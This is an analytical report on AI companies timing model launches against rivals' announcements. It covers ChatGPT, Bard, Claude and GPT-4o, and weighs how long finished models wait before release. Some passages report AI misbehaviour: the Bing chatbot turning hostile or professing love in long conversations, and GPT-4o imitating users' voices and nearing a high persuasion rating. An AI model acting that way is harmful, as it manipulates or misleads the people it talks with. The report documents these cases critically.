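# AI launches timed against rivals' announcements, and what they reveal about unreleased models

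## What a launch date can show about a finished model

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model, one day before Google opened its developer conference, Google I/O. Fortune (2024) expected Google to unveil AI updates there. Companies that build the most advanced AI models often launch them just before, on, or just after the day of a rival's announcement. Observers often conclude that the company had already finished the model and was only waiting for a good day to release it.

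A counterprogrammed launch is an announcement or release that a company times around a rival's announcement. The term comes from television, where networks schedule shows to draw viewers away from a competitor's. Such launches would be valuable evidence if they showed that companies were holding finished models, because AI companies publish little about the models they use internally, while launch dates are public. How much a launch date shows depends on what "finished" means and on how long the company knew of its rival's plans.

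### From training to public use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, describes in order the stages of building a model. The first large stage is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a usable assistant. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, as they build it.

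In post-training, the developer trains the base model on worked examples and rewards it for good answers, testing it between rounds until the results meet the developer's specifications. This stage has no natural length, because someone at the company decides when the results are good enough and could just as well ask for another round.

Safety testing overlaps with post-training. For instance, staff and outside groups check whether the model would help an attacker break into computer systems. The developer reports the results in a system card, usually at launch. Product work turns the model into something people can use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. The company also has to set prices and find enough computing power to serve its customers.

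Companies sometimes preview a model, through a public demonstration or limited trial, before most users can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that in June 2026, at the US government's request, the company first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and planned to make it generally available in the following weeks. OpenAI had already built the safeguards and published the system card, so the model was probably at or near the end of its development, even though most customers still had no access.

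A finished model is one whose training, testing and product work are done, so that only the decision to release it remains. Shelf time is the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

The line is less sharp than the definition suggests because the stages overlap in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that they blur further for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because testing before release predicts their behaviour poorly. Developers therefore keep finding and fixing faults after launch. Calling a model finished is partly a judgement about which faults can wait, and a rival's approaching announcement can change that judgement even when the model stays the same.

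### Trained, finished and announced models

Much of the confusion about launch timing comes from treating a trained model as a finished one. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI reported spending those months on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that the Substack writer miclchen made with AI help and spot-checked, dates the recruitment of outside experts to test GPT-4 to August 2022, about seven months before the launch. GPT-4 may therefore have spent almost no time finished and waiting for release.

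Voice Engine, an OpenAI system that imitates voices, is a closer example of a finished model held back from release. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finalised it in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. But the company used the prototype in the meantime for safety research and to design safeguards, so it was not idle for the whole delay.

A company's staff may use a model before much of its testing is done, so internal use doesn't show that the model is finished either. Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). At least one developer that answered a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) completed its outside safety tests only after broad internal use had begun.

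Developers can also announce a model long before they give others access to it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compared when developers announced five models with when they published the weights, the numerical values others need to run a model themselves. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened its hosted service for Kimi K3 on the day of the announcement and published the weights eleven days later. The weights of the other three models came out on the day each was announced. Recording all five models only as "launched" would hide these differences.

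Withheld capacity is a broader category that covers abilities a company has in working models but has not released to the public. A company can have plenty of it without a finished model, as with GPT-4 in late 2022. Some of it may never become a product. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to train a large model, keep it private and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Withheld capacity also doesn't have to be secret. According to the notes site jc-aiwiki, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 while supplying the model only to cybersecurity partners.

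Outsiders have few ways to measure the gap. When the testing organisation METR projected OpenAI's progress from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it assumed the model's abilities dated from 60 days earlier, in case similarly capable models had already been in internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to a machine-made summary of the report on the site URIBurner, none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. That comparison would include models that were documented but not available, such as Mythos Preview.

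### Four explanations of a matched date

When a company launches a model within a day of its rival, a popular explanation is that the model was already finished and the company held the news until it would draw the most attention away from the rival. If so, the product should work on the first day, and most users should be able to get it.

The company may instead have pulled the launch forward, which means releasing the model earlier than planned by cutting remaining work, such as a feature or a round of tests. Pulled-forward launches tend to leave traces such as missing functions, hurried documentation and early repairs. Observers can disagree about whether a particular launch was pulled forward. Search Engine Journal also thought OpenAI had timed GPT-4o against Google, and called the model a "half-finished product".

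Sometimes a company announces a model when only a demonstration is ready. It can show selected examples or give a few partners access long before it can serve millions of people safely at a price they will pay. A long gap between the announcement and general release is a sign of this. A single launch can also include parts at different stages, such as a text model in full release and voice features that are still only demonstrations.

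Finally, the dates may have coincided by chance or followed a shared calendar. Companies avoid the same holidays, and their customers plan around the same conferences. They also release often. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives official dates for September 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Opus 5.5 on the 22nd and Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd and GPT-6.1 Sol on the 29th. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) reported that both companies made announcements on the 22nd. Each of Anthropic's three releases therefore fell within two days of something from OpenAI. The timing may reflect close attention to a rival, but with so many releases in one month, some would have fallen close together anyway.

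Some observers also count events other than model launches as targets. In *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*, Wright (2026) considered OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 on November 17 alongside Anthropic's stock market debut, expected two days later. Although OpenAI may well have had the share sale in mind, counting more kinds of rival event makes it easier to find one near any launch.

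### How companies learn of rivals' dates

A company can time a launch against a rival's only if it knows the rival's date or guesses it well. This is easy with conferences, because organisers publish the dates well ahead. Competitors then know when to expect news, though not which products will appear. Android Central's *Google showcases a potential answer to GPT-4o ahead of I/O* (2024) treated OpenAI's timing of the GPT-4o launch, before Google's I/O conference, as deliberate.

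Press embargoes give shorter notice. A company briefs journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set hour, and a rival can hear about the launch from them. Rivals can also hear from customers, since large businesses often buy from several AI developers and try models early. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to the secondary site 4o4-ai. Cloud companies that host competing developers' models also have to prepare for a launch. Outside testers know too, but what they know should not reach a rival if they work under a non-disclosure agreement, as METR did on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

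Leaks can also show that a model is close, which may be enough for a competitor to prepare its own announcement and hold it for the day of the launch. On November 2, 2026, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 carried a report, *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared in the usage records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it made up 19.8% of one user's calls. The report also said that Claude Mythos 5.5 had appeared in Anthropic's source code and in the catalogue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Rivals who read it had 15 days' warning of GPT-6.2, but not the launch date. The article guessed that both companies would launch in early November, which was wrong for OpenAI.

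### The limit on remaining work

If a company learns of a rival's launch date 14 days ahead and launches on the same day, it finished any remaining work in 14 days or fewer. In general, a company with *n* days' notice and *w* days of work left can match the date only if *w* is at most *n*. If it works without a break, its model's shelf time, the wait between completion and launch, is *n* − *w* days. If the model was already finished *f* days before the company heard the news, the shelf time is *f* + *n* days. Outsiders can't determine *w* or *f* from the matching dates alone.

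| Model's state when the company learns the date | Work done before launch | Shelf time at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 90 days earlier | None | 104 days |
| Finished that day | None | 14 days |
| Ten days of work left | 10 days | 4 days |
| Fourteen days of work left | 14 days | None |
| Thirty days left under the original plan, 16 of them dropped | 14 days | None |

All five companies in the table launch on the same day, so they look the same to an outsider. The date shows that at most 14 days of work remained, but it doesn't show that the model sat finished for any length of time before launch. Judging which history is most likely requires information besides the date.

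The upper limit covers only the work the company did before launch, which may be less than it had planned, as the last row shows. It also applies only to what the company launched. A team that needed 14 days to prepare a demonstration may have needed another 200 to prepare the product. The limit also depends on how much notice the company had. A company that knows a conference date 60 days ahead has 60 days to work, enough for a good deal of post-training and testing. If a company first hears of a rival's launch the afternoon before and still matches it, the model must have been within a day of ready, though it could have reached that point the same week. If the company had set its date before hearing of the rival's plans, the match implies no limit.

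Dated records of the work, especially of outside tests, are better evidence. A model is not finished until its testing is done, so a finished model can't have waited longer than the gap between its last test and its launch. miclchen records that METR ended its tests of OpenAI's o1-preview on September 9, 2024, three days before release. For GPT-5, METR received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before release. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, another testing group, a second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 26, 2026, ten days before release. On these figures, none of the three models can have been fully finished for much more than a week before launch.

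A company may call in outside testers only after it has picked a launch date. In that case, the wait came before these final checks, when the model was already trained and working. This wait is not shelf time under the strict definition, but it is close to what observers mean when they say a company was sitting on a model. A case history therefore needs to establish both when the model first worked and when the last work on it ended.

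How quickly a company can respond to a rival also depends on how long testing takes. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. A developer that allowed four weeks could match a rival's launch on 14 days' notice only if testing was already under way. Actual testing periods have often been shorter, and miclchen lists three working days for the UK government's AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6 and seven days for METR with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5. With tests that short, a developer could learn a rival's launch date, send its model to outside testers for the first time and still launch on that date.

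## ChatGPT in November 2022 and the launches that followed it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks after deciding to do so. The most specific account of what prompted the decision came more than three years later, in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product.

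ChatGPT's release was not strictly a counterprogrammed launch, because Anthropic had announced nothing. If the account is right, OpenAI expected Anthropic to launch but didn't know when, so it had a reason to hurry but no reason to prefer a particular day.

### A two-week sprint on a long project

OpenAI had been working on chat for much longer than two weeks, though its staff give different starting points. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the project to WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that his team spent most of 2022 building its chat assistant on GPT-3.5, a language model that finished training at the beginning of that year. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager, told Gergely (2023) for *Inside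 OpenAI* that the project started in the summer of 2022.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, gave a later starting point in *Nick Turley*, a 2025 podcast interview with Rachitsky. Around the time GPT-4 finished training, volunteers at an internal hackathon tried out narrower products, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool. Testers kept using them for other things, so after a couple of months the group settled on an open-ended chatbot. These accounts are mostly consistent, since Schulman was describing the model while Morikawa and Turley were describing the product around it.

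The model needed months because much of its usefulness came from post-training. Schulman told Patel that the team eventually merged its chat data with data from its instruction-following models, and that getting good results took several rounds. Meanwhile, friends and family tried the chatbot. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that there were 30 or 40 of them, and that they liked it but didn't rave about it. The Verge reported that there were about 50, and that roughly a tenth of them used it every day.

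By mid-November, OpenAI had a working chatbot that it had not finished checking. Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that much of the system existed but nobody had tested its security. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent most of the sprint on red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults before others do.

It is unclear how thorough the testing before launch was. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that everybody at the company tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. But The Atlantic, in an article quoted by Willison (2023), reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch when it happened. The standard for release was also fairly low. Schulman told Heaven that OpenAI considered the chatbot good enough to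 release if it was more factual and safer than language models already on the market, and that "limited evaluations" suggested it was.

The team seems to have worked right up to the launch, so ChatGPT had almost no shelf time.

### Who decided, and why

The accounts disagree more about the decision itself. Reuters attributes it to Altman and to news of Anthropic's chatbot. Kim and her colleague Liam Fedus told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and chose the date, with Altman's support, because Schulman and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Neither their account nor Turley's mentions a rival. Turley told Rachitsky that the group had been prototyping for so long that he declared they would ship in ten days.

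An earlier report supports part of the Reuters story. Two months after the launch, Roose (2023) wrote in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that an executive had told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks, and that ChatGPT appeared 13 days later. According to people with knowledge of OpenAI, some executives feared that rivals would upstage the company by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that releasing an older model could bring in feedback useful for the new one.

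Fear of competitors probably affected the date. Roose's sources described it when the memory was fresh, and before the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic had become a business story. It is less certain that news about Anthropic set off the sprint, because that claim rests on anonymous recollections published in 2026, while the two companies were racing to sell shares. The staff who spoke on the record may also not have known what executives had heard, and wanting to learn from users is a more flattering motive than fear of a rival. OpenAI could have had both motives, and Schulman could have settled the date after Altman had asked for speed.

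OpenAI made little effort to draw attention to ChatGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered a free research preview to gather feedback. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider. The launch looks like a low-effort precaution, since OpenAI would already have had a chatbot out if a rival had released one the next week.

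The precaution changed OpenAI's plans. Roose's sources said the company had meant to release GPT-4 in early 2023 together with a few chatbots. Instead, it released one chatbot early, perhaps by only a couple of months, and ran it on the older model.

### The models the companies were holding

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had already had a stronger model, GPT-4, for three months. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the month OpenAI began recruiting outside testers. OpenAI released it to the public on March 14, 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August. The system card that miclchen quotes doesn't give the length of any tester's access, so we know only that outside testing before the launch lasted at most about seven months.

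OpenAI had a lot of work to do on GPT-4 in those months. Schulman said the first fine-tuned versions sometimes gave amazing answers but also invented facts and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs". He thought the model was clearly not ready for the public. Roose's sources considered it nearly ready by mid-November, but it took another four months. If executives did want ChatGPT's users to help improve GPT-4, the hurried launch was part of the remaining work.

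Anthropic's first Claude had a similar history. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that the company finished training it in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, chose to do more internal safety testing instead of releasing it because he didn't want to start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, adding that an arms race would have left too little time to build such systems safely. NDTV reported that he thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI and gained the world a few months.

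These recollections come from a man whose company markets itself partly on caution, but they match what Anthropic wrote at the time. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, said the company had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between it and publicly available systems was smaller. Fear of starting a race can explain the wait only until ChatGPT's release on November 30. Claude's general launch came 104 days later, so Anthropic probably still had testing or product work to do.

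CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that shows a company's intentions because it is expensive to take. By waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it would give up business to avoid cutting corners. But outsiders could see this only once they knew Claude existed. If Reuters is right, OpenAI sped up after hearing a rumour of the model, and Anthropic's restraint gained less time than Amodei had hoped.

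Google had talked publicly about its chatbot research for longer than either company. It presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA was really good at chat, but that the published examples showed it playing characters for fun more than helping with practical work such as rewriting code. LaMDA may therefore have needed much more training before it could do what ChatGPT did.

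Google said it was waiting because errors could damage its reputation. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the company had more reputation at stake than a startup and had to move more conservatively. Neuron Makers, an unsigned web book, also describes Google as the most cautious of the large laboratories. An account excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2023), based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, found that fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed technology companies until ChatGPT came out.

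### Bard, one day before Bing

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, and the company began fast-tracking its AI products, as Roose reported. By early January, the press had also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, planned to put ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, Bing.

On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA. Only selected testers got access, and Google promised to open it to the public in the following weeks. Microsoft presented the new Bing at its headquarters the next day. A sample answer in Google's advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken that picture in 2004 with a different telescope.

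Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 7% on February 8, erasing about $100 billion in market value. News of the error spread that day, but the error may not explain the whole fall, because investors were also comparing Microsoft's event with a Google presentation in Paris that offered little new. The error mattered more for Google than it would have for a startup. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a single false statement became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be accurate.

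Google announced Bard on February 6 and opened it 43 days later, on March 21, to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. At the time of the announcement, Google had a capable language model and a demonstration, but not a product it was willing to give the public, so the matched dates did not mean that it had been holding back a finished chatbot.

Microsoft's product was further along but also had problems. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used a next-generation model customised for search, and Microsoft confirmed on March 14 that this was GPT-4. Despite OpenAI's caution with the model, some members of the public had therefore been using a version of it for up to five weeks before OpenAI launched it by name. In long conversations Bing sometimes became hostile or declared its love for the user, so ten days after the event Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

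### Three announcements on March 14

On March 14, 2023, three companies made announcements that differed greatly in how much people could use:

- OpenAI launched GPT-4. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got it that day, while developers joined a waiting list. The model could also interpret images, but OpenAI gave that feature to a single partner at first.
- Anthropic launched Claude, to which businesses could request access. Partners including Notion and Quora had already been testing it for months.
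- Google announced an interface through which developers could build on PaLM, its large language model, and showed writing tools for Gmail and Google Docs. Only selected developers and testers could use them.

Rivals had some warning of GPT-4. On March 9, a Microsoft executive in Germany told an audience that the model would arrive the following week. If Google or Anthropic chose March 14 in response, it had at most five days to prepare its launch. That is easy to believe because both launches offered only limited access, and a company can open a waiting list in five days. But Google may instead have been responding to Microsoft's event on AI for office work, scheduled for March 16, and Anthropic may simply have been ready after months of trials with partners. The shared date doesn't show which company, if any, was responding to another.

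### Old models in hurried products

All four models in the table existed long before the public products built on them. The table dates LaMDA from its first presentation, and Google changed the model considerably before using it in Bard.

| Product | Underlying model existed by | Opened to users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5, early 2022 | November 30, 2022 | About 11 months |
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT | GPT-4, August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
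| Claude | Claude, summer 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 6 to 9 months |
| Bard | LaMDA, May 2021 | March 21, 2023 | 22 months |

OpenAI had not withheld GPT-3.5, unlike the other models. Leike told Heaven that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year before ChatGPT. Schulman thought an outsider who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT, but only with several rounds of training. The public had mainly lacked the chat training and a free website.

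The companies rushed the last stage of their launches, which affected ChatGPT's security testing, Bard's announcement, and Bing's behaviour in long conversations. The rush was also uneven. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in 2024 that Google and Microsoft had put AI into everything in a "panicked race", while OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on models and neglected products. In the passage, which Willison quotes, he pointed out that OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone. OpenAI would presumably have released it sooner if it had been intent on beating its rivals to every customer. It seems to have hurried in November in order to be first, and it slowed down once ChatGPT was out.

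### What an observer could infer in December 2022

In December 2022, an observer could have inferred very little from ChatGPT's launch date alone. Claude was not public, so the observer could not have seen the rival that may have prompted the launch. Meta had released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, on November 15 and withdrawn it after three days of criticism. According to The Verge, Galactica's failure made the OpenAI team more nervous about launching, but an observer could easily have concluded that OpenAI was taking advantage of it. The launch also coincided with NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which could have suggested another motive.

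The age of the underlying model was a better clue. OpenAI disclosed at launch that it had built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. A company that kept training larger models would probably have had something newer by November, so an observer could reasonably have guessed, correctly, that OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model. It would have been wrong to also conclude that OpenAI could release that model whenever it liked, since GPT-4 needed another 104 days.

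The launch also showed ambiguous signs of haste. Users in Japan crashed ChatGPT's servers within hours, which could have meant that OpenAI had skipped preparing for a large audience. But the company hadn't expected one. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that the chatbot would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and it passed a million in five days.

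## GPT-4o, the day before Google I/O 2024

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, it released a text model that it had barely finished testing and demonstrated a voice assistant that needed months more work. Outsiders know a lot about the weeks before the launch because employees complained about them to reporters and plaintiffs in several lawsuits have since raised its timing.

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), ChatGPT's existing voice mode used three models. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and the third read it aloud. Replies took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and the second model received no information about tone of voice or background noise. GPT-4o could reply to speech in about a third of a second. On written English and code it only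 matched GPT-4 Turbo, an existing OpenAI model, though it ran twice as fast at half the price. The main novelty was therefore the voice, which OpenAI did not release.

### From the first outside tests to the livestream

OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which came out three months after the launch. By early March 2024 the company had versions it could give to outside red-teamers. More than 100 people took part in this testing, which continued until late June and had four phases:

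- Ten people tried early checkpoints that took in text and speech and answered in both, one exchange at a time.
- Thirty people tried checkpoints that had some early safeguards and also accepted images.
- Sixty-five people tried later checkpoints and candidates for release, with better safeguards.
- Sixty-five people held live conversations with the final candidates through the voice mode of ChatGPT's iPhone app.

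All four phases of red-teaming involved spoken answers, and OpenAI asked the testers to concentrate on the risks that speech added. The six weeks of red-teaming after the launch therefore show that the voice mode was unfinished, but little about the text model. OpenAI counted just over 70 outside experts on launch day, so it was probably still adding testers afterwards.

The public got a first look at the text model on April 29, when an unexplained model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, the programmer Willison (2024) found its answers comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better. Willison (2024) noted that LMSYS, the group behind the site, let developers test unreleased models under invented names. On May 7 an error message revealed that the model was running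 on OpenAI's systems. By the time Willison (2024) wrote *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, the model had a new name and visitors could no longer choose it directly.

The model was almost certainly a version of GPT-4o. If so, anyone following the site, possibly including people at Google, knew two weeks before the launch that OpenAI had a text model good enough to test in public.

Sam Altman added to the speculation by joking on X about the mystery chatbot. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that on Friday, May 10, OpenAI said it was not about to launch GPT-5 or a search product, and that Google's shares rose slightly.

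Google also tried to preempt OpenAI's announcement. About 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream on Monday, it posted a video of its own voice assistant, as Business Insider's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI by teasing its new AI* (2024) reported. In the video, a man points his phone's camera at a stage and asks what is happening, and the assistant replies that people seem to be setting up for a large event. Google was due to present its AI work the next day, so it probably had demonstrations ready and could post one early with little extra work.

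OpenAI gave its demonstration live. Metz and Ghaffary reported that the sound often cut out and that the assistant, after helping a researcher with algebra, added a flirtatious remark about an outfit.

### What people could use that week

On launch day, OpenAI began giving GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, who got a lower message limit. They could send it text and images and get text back. Developers could build on the same functions immediately. Willison found the model noticeably faster than GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI also began releasing a ChatGPT app for Mac to paying users, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024).

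OpenAI promised some paying subscribers an early (alpha) trial of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". It also published pictures that GPT-4o had made, but did not yet let users make their own. Some people seem to have missed these limits, because two days later Willison wrote a post explaining that ChatGPT's "4o" mode was not running the new features yet.

At its conference, Google's most direct answer to OpenAI's voice assistant was Project Astra, an assistant that watches through a camera and talks about what it sees. Hassabis (2024), who runs Google DeepMind, called the systems behind it prototypes in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*. They processed video continuously, combined it with speech into a timeline of events and stored the result for quick recall. Hassabis said some of these abilities would reach Google's products later in the year.

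The table draws on the two companies' posts and on the longer list by McHugh-Johnson (2024), in *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*.

| | Available that week | For selected testers or a waiting list | Demonstrated or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 13 | GPT-4o for text and image questions, in ChatGPT and for developers; Mac app for paying users | Further access for red-teamers | New voice mode; live video; pictures made by GPT-4o |
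| Google, May 14 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro in public preview; 1.5 Pro for paying Gemini subscribers; AI summaries in US search results | 1.5 Pro with twice the input length; Imagen 3, a picture generator | Project Astra; spoken summaries of documents; Gemma 2, an open model |

OpenAI and Google both released text models but only demonstrated the assistants that could see and talk. Google took a long time to turn Project Astra into products. A year later, Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025) still listed live features from the project as new.

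Google had a reason to show unfinished work at I/O because the conference date was fixed. OpenAI had no such deadline until it chose to announce GPT-4o the day before.

### The voice mode's missed date

OpenAI postponed the voice trial on June 25, 43 days after the livestream, 9to5Google (2024) reported. It had planned to start with a small group of subscribers in late June but now needed another month. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company said it was still improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and preparing its computers to serve millions of people without slowing the replies. It hoped to give all paying subscribers access in the autumn but set no date for the video and screen-sharing features it had also demonstrated.

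The voice mode was working by late June, when OpenAI accidentally gave it to a few users. One of them recorded it telling a spooky story with thunder in the background. Willison (2024) reports in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* that OpenAI confirmed the mistake. The voice mode is thus a clear case of a company withholding a working capability that was not yet a finished product.

The system card describes some of the work that remained. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people from their voices 83% of the time, and the deployed version did so 98% of the time. When users asked about traits such as a speaker's accent or race, the share of acceptable responses rose from 60% to 84%. In rare cases during testing, the model began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI built a separate program to detect this and cut off the answer.

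In May, OpenAI had also presented singing as something the old voice mode couldn't do. The new voice mode was still in a limited trial on August 8, 87 days after the livestream. For that trial, OpenAI told the model not to sing at all, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

### The one-week safety tests

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules it had adopted for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. Under the framework, OpenAI scores each model's risk in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores "medium" or lower in every category once safeguards are in place.

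In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Many employees were dismayed, though they had expected the model to pass.

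OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some features to continue its safety work.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to work that way again. He had seen the problem coming in April and discussed it with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then spent a few weeks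 rehearsing and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it could start testing as soon as the model arrived.

In October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Their sources said the teams had nine days and sometimes worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not move. The tests were not fully complete or verified at launch, so the safety team relied on a preliminary judgement that the model was safe to release.

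One source also described a later dispute about GPT-4o's persuasion rating. OpenAI had rated the model "medium", but after the launch a safety researcher told colleagues that the true rating might be "high", which would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that the later tests behind this claim had a methodological flaw. In the published tests, political articles and chatbots from GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI said this only just reached "medium".

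There is a fairly good case that a week was enough for the other three categories. OpenAI had tested earlier versions during training, and the final model was about as capable with text as one it already sold. METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4 on long tasks that require a model to act on its own. But METR and Apollo Research both tested GPT-4o only after the launch, so their findings could not have affected the decision to release it.

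Persuasion was the only category where GPT-4o was near a boundary, though that boundary was between "low" and "medium". Additional time would have been most useful there. Public evidence doesn't settle whether the later "high" result was an error.

### How much Google's date mattered

The Washington Post's sources blamed OpenAI's leaders for the date but did not mention Google's conference. Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI knew that Google would announce many AI features on May 14 and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. They said OpenAI scheduled its livestream for the day before to draw attention away from Google and avoid the impression that it was falling behind. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released models.

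Haste alone would be weak evidence against that denial, because OpenAI also hurried when no rival had an event. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, said OpenAI repeatedly rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. Kahn and colleagues reported a similar fight over o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed that September. One source said Altman wanted it released quickly to impress investors in a funding round and that staff were still refining it after the launch. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee defended that release as rigorously tested.

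Murati's refusal to give the safety staff another week is better evidence that OpenAI timed the launch against Google's conference. A company that is merely impatient can usually allow another week, especially if its technology chief has done so before, but this delay would have put GPT-4o after the conference. Although only one anonymous source reported the refusal, it fits the party invitations and the April discussions, which both show that OpenAI had picked a date before it had test results.

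If the preparedness team knew by the time of the April discussions that a May launch would be tight, it had 13 to 42 days' warning. That was enough time to prepare for the tests, though the team couldn't run them until it had the final model.

### The lawsuits about the launch

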